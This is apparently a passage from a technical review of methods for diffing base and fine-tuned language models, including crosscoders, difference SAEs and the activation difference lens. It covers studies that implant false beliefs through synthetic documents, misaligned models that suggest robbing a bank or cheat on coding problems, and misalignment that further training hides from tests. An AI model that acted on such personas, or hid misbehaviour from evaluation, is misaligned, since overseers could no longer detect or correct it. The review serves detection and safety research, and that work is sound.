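Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, one with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. Both had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100, and both were trained on equal parts web text and chat. They called a latent chat-only if its base decoder vector was at most a fifth as long as its chat decoder vector.

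The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents. For 2,132 of them (67%), Latent Scaling gave a ratio above 0.6, the threshold above which Minder and colleagues count a latent as falsely chat-only. This standard is lenient, since it would not flag the latent in the shrinkage example. Only 201 of the 3,176 had both an error ratio and a reconstruction ratio below 0.4.

The BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents, one of which was false. BatchTopK doesn't penalise the length of decoder vectors, so it doesn't push weak base vectors to zero. It also limits how many latents fire, which favours the three-latent dictionary (130 firings) over the two-latent one (230). Even the most exclusive latent had a base vector about 9% as long as its chat vector, so the L1 penalty seems to have produced the many latents with a base vector of zero.

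They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models, including two narrower kinds of fine-tuning:

| Tuned model | Tuned-only latents with L1 | Share false | Tuned-only latents with BatchTopK | Number false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, further tuned on medicine | 246 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
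| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further trained by reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | 0 |

These results cast doubt on earlier claims that relied on a list of exclusive latents from an L1 crosscoder to show that fine-tuning added concepts. BatchTopK made no mistakes in the last two rows, but only because it found no candidates. Perhaps the medical and reasoning training added no new directions, or the changes were too small for the crosscoder to assign latents to them.

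BatchTopK still favours shared latents, because they lower the error in both models. Minder and colleagues removed this bias by choosing the active latents for each model separately. This produced more chat-only latents, but it also increased decoupling, and the number of latents that passed the test did not rise.

Shrinkage may also help explain why exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones in the comparison by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. In the L1 crosscoder on Gemma, chat-only latents with higher error ratios tended to fire more often (rank correlation 0.83). But exclusive latents often fired more than shared ones in the BatchTopK crosscoder too, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation.

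### Whether the latents account for chat behaviour

Passing Latent Scaling shows that a latent is largely absent from the base model's activations, but not that the chat model uses it. To test for use, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation $x^B$ and added the contributions of a set $S$ of latents, using their chat decoder vectors:

$$x^B+\sum_{j\in S}z_j\,d_j^T$$

They ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. The baseline was the divergence with the base activation alone. The further a set of latents reduces the divergence below this baseline, the more of the chat model's behaviour those latents explain.

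On 512 conversations, replacing the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation with its reconstruction of the chat activation reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the second to tenth tokens of each response. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so the L1 crosscoder had captured about as much of the behavioural difference as the BatchTopK one, but its decoder norms were a poor guide to which latents were responsible for that difference.

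The researchers showed this by ranking 3,176 latents from each crosscoder by relative decoder norm and adding each half to the base activation. With BatchTopK, adding the top half reduced the divergence on the first nine tokens by 50%, compared with 6% for the bottom half. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the best half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. One would expect this if many high-norm latents were decoupled, because the base activation would already contain the concept and adding the latent would make it too strong.

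However, the dictionary misses much of the behavioural difference. Swapping in only the chat model's reconstruction error reduced the divergence over full responses slightly more than swapping in the reconstruction did. (The two reductions can total more than 100% because KL divergence is not additive.) On the first few tokens, where a response starts to look like a refusal or an answer, the error reduced the divergence much less than the reconstruction did. The crosscoder seems to capture how the chat model opens a response better than how it continues, so a new concept that matters later could easily be missing from the list of latents.

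### Concepts, cues and template tokens

The 134 chat-only latents were highly interpretable. Minder and colleagues also used a harder automated interpretability test than usual, in which the passages that do not activate a latent are similar in meaning to those that do. The BatchTopK latents scored about equally well regardless of how chat-specific they were. Among the L1 latents, those most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored much lower.

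They also wrote short prompts to test what individual latents respond to. The table gives the latent's highest activation in brackets, along with the share of its activations that fall on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

| Latent | Prompts with a strong response | Prompts with a weak response or none | On template tokens | Concept or cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
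| False information | "The Eiffel tower is in Texas" (48) | "The Eiffel tower is in Paris" (0) | 16% | Unclear |
| Personal questions | "When were you scared?" (57) | "When are people scared?" (16) | 28% | Unclear |
| Harmful instructions | "How to build a bomb?" (76) | "Why are men so evil?" (0) | 27% | Unclear |
| Stereotypes | "Why are men so evil?" (54), "I really don't like french people!" (48) | "How to build a bomb?" (0) | 32% | Perhaps a concept |
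| Information the model lacks | "What is the current Gold price?" (52), a question about yesterday's baseball (46) | "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) | 39% | Probably a concept |
| Requests for detail | A "detailed" (82) or "lengthy" (81) cake recipe | A "one sentence" cake recipe (0) | 93% | Probably a concept |

The best evidence is for the latent that fires when the model lacks information. Two questions contain the phrase "current Gold price", but the latent fires only on the one that requires up-to-date information. It also fires on a baseball question with different wording. These prompts therefore test, on a very small scale, whether the latent responds to the concept or only to the wording.

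The false-information latent responds to a change of one word, but it may be reacting to an odd combination of words, since "Texas" is unusual near "Eiffel tower". Testing it on a true sentence about the replica in Texas, or on a common misconception in ordinary wording, would help separate the two explanations. The personal-questions latent could similarly be responding to the word "you". It still responds, though more weakly, to a question about people in general, so it does not depend entirely on that word, but a request like "Can you help me with fractions?" would be a better test.

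The latent for harmful instructions comes closest to the harm latent a developer would hope to find after refusal training. It doesn't activate on insults or stereotypes, so it isn't a general detector of offensive text. But it could still be a detector for weapons vocabulary, because the prompts don't include a harmless request containing "bomb" or a dangerous request without such a word.

Steering doesn't settle this either. When Minder and colleagues steered the model with the harmful-instructions latent on the prompt "How do I make cheese?", it first said it could not give instructions and mentioned safety. With the stereotypes latent, at five times its maximum activation, it warned about harmful stereotypes instead. Both times, it went on to talk about making cheese. The two latents clearly affect the output differently, but a latent that detects only words could have those effects too.

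About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on template tokens. The base model presumably saw few of these tokens in its original training, so a latent that only detected them would be new for a trivial reason. But a latent can fire on a template token and still depend on what the user wrote before it. The latent for requests for detail has 93% of its activations on template tokens, yet it responds strongly to a prompt for a "lengthy" recipe and not at all to one for a "one sentence" recipe, though both prompts contain the same template tokens. It seems to encode what the user requested at the end of the turn.

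Template tokens also affect behaviour. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's everywhere else, the output was as close to the chat model's as with the most chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly closer. They did not report how many of the 40% change with the content of the request. This would be worth measuring because a latent that fires equally on every marker detects only a surface cue.

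### Old concepts in new places

Even a latent that passes every test so far may represent an old concept. Minder and colleagues call it a significant limitation that they can't distinguish "truly novel latents" from existing ones whose activation patterns have shifted.

Latent Scaling checks for a concept in the base model only on tokens where the latent fires. If fine-tuning makes an existing feature active in new contexts, the crosscoder may learn a separate chat-only latent for those contexts. The feature is inactive in the base model on those tokens, so the Latent Scaling ratio is 0 and the latent wrongly appears chat-specific.

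The refusal latents are likely candidates for this, since refusal in Gemma 2 2B depends largely on directions that existed before fine-tuning. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, however, Minder and colleagues found no chat-only latent whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of a shared or base-only latent. This is some evidence against exact copies, but the cut-off is strict. Only 61% of the shared latents had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their own two decoder vectors, so the test could easily miss a duplicate of one of the rest.

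### SAEs trained on the difference

Several later designs address the bias towards shared latents. The simplest replaces the crosscoder with an ordinary SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations, $x^T-x^B$. Any feature with the same strength and direction in both models cancels out, so the dictionary needs no latents for it.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, tested this on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The difference SAE's reconstruction closed 88% of the KL gap between the base activations and the chat model's normal output, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's. The difference SAE's error alone closed 30%, compared with 60% for the crosscoder's. When they used only the latents that Latent Scaling rated most chat-specific, the difference SAE closed 40% to 60% of the gap, and the crosscoder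 closed 10% to 20%.

The difference SAE had more such latents, so they also trained a small one with 2,304 latents in total. It still closed 82% of the gap with all its latents, and 37% or 55% with only the most chat-specific ones, depending on the cut-off. The advantage therefore doesn't come from having more latents.

A difference SAE finds changes, and many changes are not new concepts. If fine-tuning rotates a feature from $\phi$ to $\phi'$, the difference contains $\phi'-\phi$ whenever the feature is active. The SAE may learn a latent for this change that matches neither model's direction for the feature. Fine-tuning also leaves a difference when it strengthens an old feature or makes it active in new contexts.

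Dumas and colleagues also trained an SAE on the chat model alone and applied Latent Scaling to its latents. They list as a drawback that this approach will struggle to detect old latents that the chat model uses in new contexts, but that could be an advantage for deciding whether a concept is new. If one latent covers 60 tokens where both models have the concept and 40 where only the chat model does, its ratio is 0.6, and a researcher would not mistake it for a new concept. The crosscoder would assign the 40 tokens to a separate latent with a ratio of 0. The chat model's SAE helps only if it doesn't also split the two contexts. The same post mentions another option, the tied crosscoder, in which one latent can have different activations in the two models.

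### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken designed the dedicated feature crosscoder mainly to compare models with different architectures. It divides the dictionary into latents exclusive to each model and latents shared by both. Each model's reconstruction uses only its own latents and the shared ones, so an exclusive latent's decoder vector for the other model is exactly zero. Exclusive latents therefore no longer have to help reconstruct both models' activations to compete with shared ones.

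They first tested the new design on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two models. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts, but it usually produced more false positives. They consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

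For real models, they devised an exclusivity score that doesn't rely on decoder norms. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's to translate a latent's decoder vector. They then steered each model with its version of the vector, and Claude scored the difference between the effects from 1 (identical) to 5 (completely different). This score at least allows for rotation, which Latent Scaling does not. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, exclusive latents from the new design scored 5 more often than those from a standard crosscoder.

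One Qwen latent controlled how closely answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and it appeared in every training run. A Llama latent for American exceptionalism appeared in four of five runs. But Jiralerspong and Bricken write that most exclusive latents do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour, and Anthropic's account of the project cautions that one comparison can produce thousands of exclusive latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that exclusivity describes a representation, not a concept. Llama may well have learned the Party's positions without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's.

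This design also can't show on its own whether fine-tuning added anything, because the researcher chooses the number of exclusive latents in advance, for example 5% of the dictionary for each model. Even two identical models would get thousands of latents labelled exclusive. The label therefore only marks candidates, and evidence that a latent is new has to come from other tests.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) applies a related approach to the models' computations. Its adapters approximate how fine-tuning changed the output of each MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. By construction, every adapter latent corresponds to a change from fine-tuning. But the MLP could just be outputting an old concept in a new context, so these latents don't establish that fine-tuning taught a new concept either.

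### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, focus on narrow fine-tuning, where BatchTopK crosscoders may find nothing. Their design combines a crosscoder with the idea behind difference SAEs. It uses BatchTopK, reserves 20% of the latents for what the models share, and allows more of those to fire. An extra loss term trains the other latents, $z_\Delta$, to predict the difference between the activations:

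$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\lVert (x^T-x^B)-(W^T-W^B)\,z_\Delta\rVert_2^2$$

Here $W^T$ and $W^B$ contain the decoder vectors of these latents for each model. The shared latents can't contribute to the prediction, so they can't account for the difference. To make small changes easier to find, Kassem and colleagues also had the base model answer 100,000 general prompts and the tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran every answer through both models. The fine-tuned behaviour can show up in these answers even if the researcher can't access the fine-tuning data.

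They tested the method on ten model organisms, which are models fine-tuned to have a known odd property. Two had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one gave hints about a secret word without saying it, and one had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences. The other six had each learned to give harmful advice on one subject and then behaved badly more generally. A method succeeded on a model if it found a latent that matched the planted behaviour both in its effect under steering and in the texts that activated it most strongly.

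Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five (the paper gives both figures for one version). These failures are misses, though Kassem and colleagues call them false positives. Given only the latents' top texts and some steered answers, a language model could identify the purpose of the fine-tuning about as well as the activation difference lens, which needs no SAE. The lens did better only on the preference for cats. But Kassem and colleagues took the lens's scores from earlier work and did not run it under the same conditions.

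They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a control that every method of this kind should have. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent passed the steering and text checks. The method evidently doesn't produce false differences when the models are identical.

But the latents it finds in real comparisons are not exclusive in the original sense. In one test, the most extreme latent had a relative norm of about 0.525, so its tuned decoder vector was about 11% longer than its base vector. The cosine between the two vectors was typically around 0.2. By the usual criteria, this is a shared latent that points in different directions in the two models, which could reflect rotation or unrelated features active on the same tokens. The latent helps locate what fine-tuning changed, but its norms are not evidence that the base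 model lacked the concept.

The latents also activate on a mixture of concepts and cues. The strongest latent for harmful advice activates on risky investments, manipulation and sexual role-play, which share little vocabulary. The latents for the cat preference activate on the word "cats" and on number patterns like those in the training data. Kassem and colleagues did not test any of these latents on paraphrases.

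Steering the base model gives some evidence of reuse. Adding the harmful-advice latent made the base model give harmful advice, and Kassem and colleagues conclude that the ability was already present but normally inactive. The evidence is weaker for the false facts. Steering made the base model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it otherwise rejected. The model may already have had an inactive version of that belief, but steering it strongly towards baking in general could also make it agree with a leading question about cakes. Steering with an ordinary baking direction at the same strength would help distinguish these explanations.

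## What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind: constant offsets and existing personas

A model fine-tuned only on documents about cake may afterwards be biased towards the topic on every input, even a page of tax law. Comparing it with its base model would reveal a clear internal change related to cake. But a change that is present on every input doesn't help the model tell cake from tax law, so it is poor evidence that fine-tuning taught a concept.

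### Constant offsets and conditional representations

When the base and tuned models read the same text $t$, we can split the difference between their activations into two parts:

$$x^T(t)-x^B(t)=\mu+\nu(t)$$

The constant offset $\mu$ is the same for every text, while the conditional part $\nu(t)$ depends on the text's content. A representation of a concept has to be conditional, because it must be stronger when the concept is relevant.

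An offset can still change behaviour on only some inputs. Suppose the model brings up cake whenever its cake feature's activation exceeds 1, and that in the base model the activation is 0.1 on tax law, 0.7 on a bread recipe and 1.2 on a cake recipe. An offset of 0.5 raises these to 0.6, 1.2 and 1.7, so the tuned model also brings up cake when someone asks about bread. The gaps between the three activations are the same as before, so the new behaviour does not show that the model has learned something about bread.

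### The activation difference lens

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) developed a simple way to find such offsets, called the activation difference lens, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 unrelated web texts, recorded middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each text, and averaged the difference between the models at each position. Averaging cancels most of the variation between texts and leaves five vectors, one per position.

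They interpreted these vectors with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt of repeated words so that the model continues with words that match the vector. They also steered the tuned model with each vector on ordinary chat prompts, at the highest strength that kept the answers coherent. For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope produced words such as "stocks", "options" and "investments". When they steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

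The tests covered 33 model organisms built from seven models. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six on bad advice, six to conceal a secret word, and one on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats. An agent based on GPT-5 received the lens results and could send five prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. It identified the broad training objective for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without the lens did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. This standard was lenient, since naming the general subject of the false facts was enough. Under a stricter standard that required specific details, the figures were 30% and 1%.

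A feature can have a large average strength without being constant. One that appears at strength 10 in a tenth of the texts has the same average as one that appears at strength 1 in all of them. The first five tokens of a random web page contain little that would trigger a conditional representation, so much of what the lens finds is probably a real offset. The offset is not perfectly constant, though, because the traces tended to weaken at later positions. *The Illusion of Expertise* (2026) isolates the offset more directly in models that process images, by feeding them blank, shuffled or random-noise pictures that contain nothing to trigger the conditional part.

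Later variants read the offset differently. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) multiplies it by a matrix that estimates its effect on the final layer, because a direction in a middle layer may not mean the same thing in the final one.

### Why training produces an offset

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can lower its loss by expecting cake before it has read a word. They tested this by replacing the tuned model's activation along the offset direction with the base model's. For an offset vector $\delta$, the new activation is

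$$\tilde{x}=P\,x^B+(I-P)\,x^T,\qquad P=\frac{\delta\delta^\top}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along $\delta$, and $I-P$ keeps the rest. On the fine-tuning documents, this made all three models they tested worse at predicting the text. On unrelated web text, it made the Qwen and Llama models better, as one would expect if the offset were a form of overfitting. The Gemma model got slightly worse, but no more so than when they replaced its activations along comparison directions, which were differences between randomly chosen activations. Fine-tuning had changed Gemma's activations so much that swapping in any part of the base model's did some damage.

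However, the experiment removes more than the constant. If the tuned model also learned to represent cake along $\delta$ in some contexts but not others, the replacement undoes that change too, which could explain some of the harm on the fine-tuning documents. *The Illusion of Expertise* instead subtracts a fixed multiple of the average difference, which would not remove the context-dependent part.

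If overfitting is the cause, adding other text to the training data should weaken the traces. Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 false-fact documents with up to 80,000 web documents. One web document for every ten synthetic ones weakened the traces considerably. At one for one, no agent with the lens averaged a grade above the level for naming the broad subject. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially the Llama model, whose traces had dropped to baseline with the smallest addition of web documents. Using fewer synthetic documents similarly reduced how well the models learned the false facts.

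Mixing should not remove the offset entirely. With two web documents for every synthetic one, a third of the training texts are still about the false fact, so a model still lowers its training loss by giving the subject a much higher probability than ordinary text would justify. This is consistent with *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the two models' next-token scores instead of their activations and found more relevant tokens than the lens at every mixing ratio up to two to one. Traces may therefore remain even where the lens misses them.

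Broad chat-tuning left almost no readable trace, and specialised training on more varied data left a weaker trace than narrow fine-tuning did. Minder and colleagues also compared false-fact organisms with the models from before chat-tuning. The average difference then included all of the chat-tuning, but the last, narrow stage of training dominated it, and the agent did about as well as in the earlier comparison.

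### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

A model with an offset towards cake may still have learned something about cake. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models really believe facts implanted by synthetic documents. They count a belief as deep if the model applies it in related situations, keeps it under pressure, and represents it the way it represents true statements.

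The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to an inverse-cube law of gravity. One model learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked it to write software for a smart oven, draft safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these questions mentions the false temperature, so a model that had only memorised the sentence should not apply it. Document-trained models usually passed such tests, except on the most absurd claims. Models given the claim in the prompt also did well, but they often gave it up when challenged. The document-trained models usually kept it, even when told to reason from first principles or after four rounds of debate with another model.

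Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but were much worse at applying the fact elsewhere. Two models can give the same answer to "At what temperature should I bake a cake?" even though only one has integrated the fact with its other information about ovens.

For the internal test, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to separate true from false general statements. It usually classified the implanted claim as true and the correct one as false. The probe gave similar results for claims that appeared only in the prompt, so its results alone are weak evidence that the model believes the implanted claim.

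In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and searched for any direction that would expose the false ones. They found one that worked for most of the claims, but it failed on all the events after the model's original training data ended and on three of five plausible earlier ones. When they used an SAE to interpret this direction, they found features for truth, but also for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, so the direction may have partly detected the documents' style instead of disbelief.

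### Whether an offset and a belief can coexist

A constant offset could not have produced the ordinary truth probe's results. A linear probe gives an activation $x$ the score $w\cdot x+b$ and classifies the statement as true if the score is positive. An offset $\mu$ adds the same amount, $w\cdot\mu$, to every score. Suppose the correct temperature scores 2 and a false one scores −2. Adding 3 to both scores makes the probe classify both as true, and subtracting 3 makes it classify both as false, but no offset can swap the two labels. In the models that fooled the probe, fine-tuning must therefore have changed the activations at that layer by an amount that depends on the input.

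The same kind of training can produce both a constant offset and a belief. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained only on synthetic documents brought up the subject of the implanted belief in distantly related conversations. The average difference in activations between the fine-tuned and original models on ordinary web text also revealed the subject, as it had with the activation difference lens. To reduce this, they added an equal number of web documents and started each synthetic document with a fixed tag, which the model was not trained to predict. The model could then learn to expect such documents only after the tag. It brought up the subject much less but mostly kept the belief.

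The offset and the belief are therefore at least partly separate. The degree of separation may depend on the model, since Minder and colleagues' small Llama model lost much of both. Tying a fact closely to a cue might also make the belief shallower. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), models learned to accept whichever fact the prompt stated, and gave it up under pressure more readily than models with ordinary document training. But the difference may instead come from the smaller training set, which had only 200 to 500 documents per fact, compared with 10,000 for the ordinary method.

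### Emergent misalignment

Narrow fine-tuning can also strengthen a concept that the model learned in original training. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the effect largely disappeared when nearly identical code came with an explanation that it was for a security course. The apparent intention therefore seems to have mattered more than the wording.

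Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers. All the resulting models were broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Training on correct answers did not cause misalignment.

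Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made the model broadly malicious. A reward is only a score for each answer, which carries very little information about how to be malicious in general, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training draws on a representation the model already had.

### Finding the toxic persona latent

To look for that representation, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on text from GPT-4o's original training data. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and ranked each latent by the increase in its average value:

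$$\Delta_j=\mathbb{E}[z_j^{T}]-\mathbb{E}[z_j^{B}]$$

They averaged this increase over nine models trained on obviously wrong answers or insecure code, and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest average increase. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these latents and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%.

The strongest latent was number 10 in the ranking, which they call the toxic persona latent. It fires on the speech of morally questionable characters in ordinary text and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) in chats, especially jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this latent made it answer like a comically evil character, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. Many of the other nine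 latents related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

This is the clearest case of fine-tuning strengthening an existing concept. Wang and colleagues interpreted the latent using text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and it could make the model malicious even before fine-tuning. They explain that playing a bad character makes bad advice more likely, so training on bad advice strengthens the character, and the model then behaves badly on other subjects too.

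The latent also looks more like a concept than a list of words. It fires on villains' dialogue and on jailbreak prompts, which are worded quite differently, and the tokens that activate it often have no obvious connection to toxicity. But Wang and colleagues did not test it with paraphrases or with toxic words in harmless passages.

Because the SAE was trained before fine-tuning, finding an existing latent does not rule out that fine-tuning also created a new one. Ranking latents by average change also does not separate constant offsets from changes that depend on the input. The toxic persona latent's rank does not show whether it rose as much on a tax-law page as on a request for money, but running the same comparison on neutral text would show this.

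Different training sets also affected different latents. Training on obviously wrong advice increased the activation of latents for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice did so for a latent for understatement. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors. A single evil persona therefore does not fully explain the behavior, even in GPT-4o.

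### Detection and repair

The increase in the toxic persona latent perfectly separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones, partly because the researchers had used many of the same models to choose the latent. Training on data that is only partly bad is a better test. The latent rose clearly when 5% of the training answers were bad, while misaligned answers first appeared when the share was between 25% and 75%. The latent also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems but scored zero on the main misalignment test. It could therefore serve as an early warning, although Wang and colleagues point out that they already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

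Ranking latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, still put the toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents in the top 100. A developer reading that list might have noticed the problem without knowing about it in advance.

After only 35 steps of fine-tuning on secure code, with four examples per step, the model trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice instead reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.5%, but it still wrote insecure code more often than it did after fine-tuning on secure code.

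The repair may be incomplete even though it is fast. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding other data, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, hid emergent misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts resembling the original training data. Similarly, with the false facts, adding web text removed much of the trace on unrelated inputs but left most of the belief.

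In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to repair the model, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid repair disappeared. They did not test GPT-4o, so the OpenAI result may not depend on length. Matching the length of good and bad answers is an easy control, though, and any study of repair should include it.

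### Replications in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the SAE analysis on four open models. They improved the comparison by subtracting the activations of a model trained on good advice in the same field. This cancels out any latent that rises only because the training was about medicine.

Most of the 200 latents with the largest increases in activation had no obvious connection to misalignment, so the researchers read the latents' descriptions and picked 25 to 39 plausible ones per model. Steering with about a fifth of these could make an aligned model misaligned, while steering with random latents from the same top 200 almost never did. The size of a latent's increase did not predict how well steering worked, so the ranking is useful for finding candidates but not for choosing between them.

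| Model | Strongest latent | Misaligned answers when steered | Highest rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Rigid rules about gender | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propaganda-like praise | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 27% |

Vetter and colleagues then looked for the kinds of text that could have produced these latents. Among a million web documents, the strongest matches to the latents included descriptions of villains and stories of domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, even when they were put in question-and-answer form. The best attempt produced 4.6% misaligned answers and 32% incoherent ones. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same documents raised the misaligned share to 10.4%, with under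 10% incoherent. Random documents treated the same way gave 4.0% misaligned answers in the same fine-tuned model.

They suggest that fine-tuning ties an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one. That is plausible, but the contrast between human and synthetic text means that the form of the training data matters as well as its content. In addition, their method can find only features that already exist.

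Nadaf tested without an SAE whether training depends on the existing persona. In Qwen2.5-14B, Nadaf placed the same answer after an instruction describing either a reckless or a cautious speaker, and measured how the activations on the answer changed. Because the answer was identical, its wording could not account for the difference. Removing the directions of this difference from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

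This is stronger evidence of reuse than steering alone, because it shows what happens when fine-tuning cannot use the existing representation. However, the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have prevented misalignment only by preventing the training from working. Nadaf tested only one model, which had already been chat-tuned, so the persona directions could come from that stage instead of the original training. In Nadaf's experiments, insecure code also produced no more misaligned answers than the same code presented as teaching material.

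### Challenges to the persona account

Training on harmless data can also produce some misaligned answers. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones, and between 4.5% and 5.9% of the coherent answers counted as misaligned. Rates this low can therefore occur without a malicious persona. The 4.6% from fine-tuning on human documents falls within this range, but the 62% from steering Gemma 3 is far above it.

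The misaligned models don't all have the same persona, either. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. After bad medical, financial or sports advice, the models chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. After insecure code or bad legal or security advice, they always chose the aligned one. Yet when given each question ten times, the models trained on bad legal or security advice gave at least one harmful answer to over 90% of the questions.

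In preliminary measurements, the directions for harmful behaviour and for a model's self-description were nearly perpendicular, so fine-tuning may change one without the other. A latent that tracks villainous speech could be a good detector for one group of models but miss something important about the other.

Percentages from different studies are also hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that the misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that models with similar rates can behave quite differently. The best evidence for the persona account therefore comes from comparisons within each study against controls such as random latents or random directions.

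### Model organisms as stand-ins for ordinary fine-tuning

Researchers use model organisms to find out whether their tools would work on real models. Constant offsets make many of these tests too easy, because a tool can succeed by finding a subject that is present on every token. Ordinary chat-tuning seems to leave almost no such trace. The ten organisms on which Delta-Crosscoder succeeded were of these narrow kinds. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which describes the differences in words, also uses some organisms of these kinds. Misaligned organisms have a further drawback as tests of whether a tool can find new concepts, since the persona seems to be in the model already.

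Adding unrelated data is not a reliable remedy. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small model organisms with three harmless quirks, such as recommending Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. Adding an equal amount of other data made the quirk harder to detect in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and about as easy as before in four. Minder and colleagues did not hold the strength of the behaviour constant, so weaker learning may explain part of the drop they saw.

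Two other methods more often made the quirks hard to find: building the quirk into the model's original post-training data, and training a different model on the organism's answers. The second cut the oracles' average accuracy from 41% to 16%. Szablewski and colleagues left SAEs out of the main results because they gave so little useful signal on any of these organisms. These models had about a billion parameters, and larger ones may be different, but the results are a reason to doubt that the success with the toxic persona will carry over.

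An organism can also be unrealistic in ways that hide its quirk. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training often damages general abilities. In one set of organisms, a tool for reading activations as words worked better on the less damaged ones. The researchers also used the activation difference lens to score realism, where 100% means no readable trace. Organisms trained on documents about false baking facts scored 75% to 78%.

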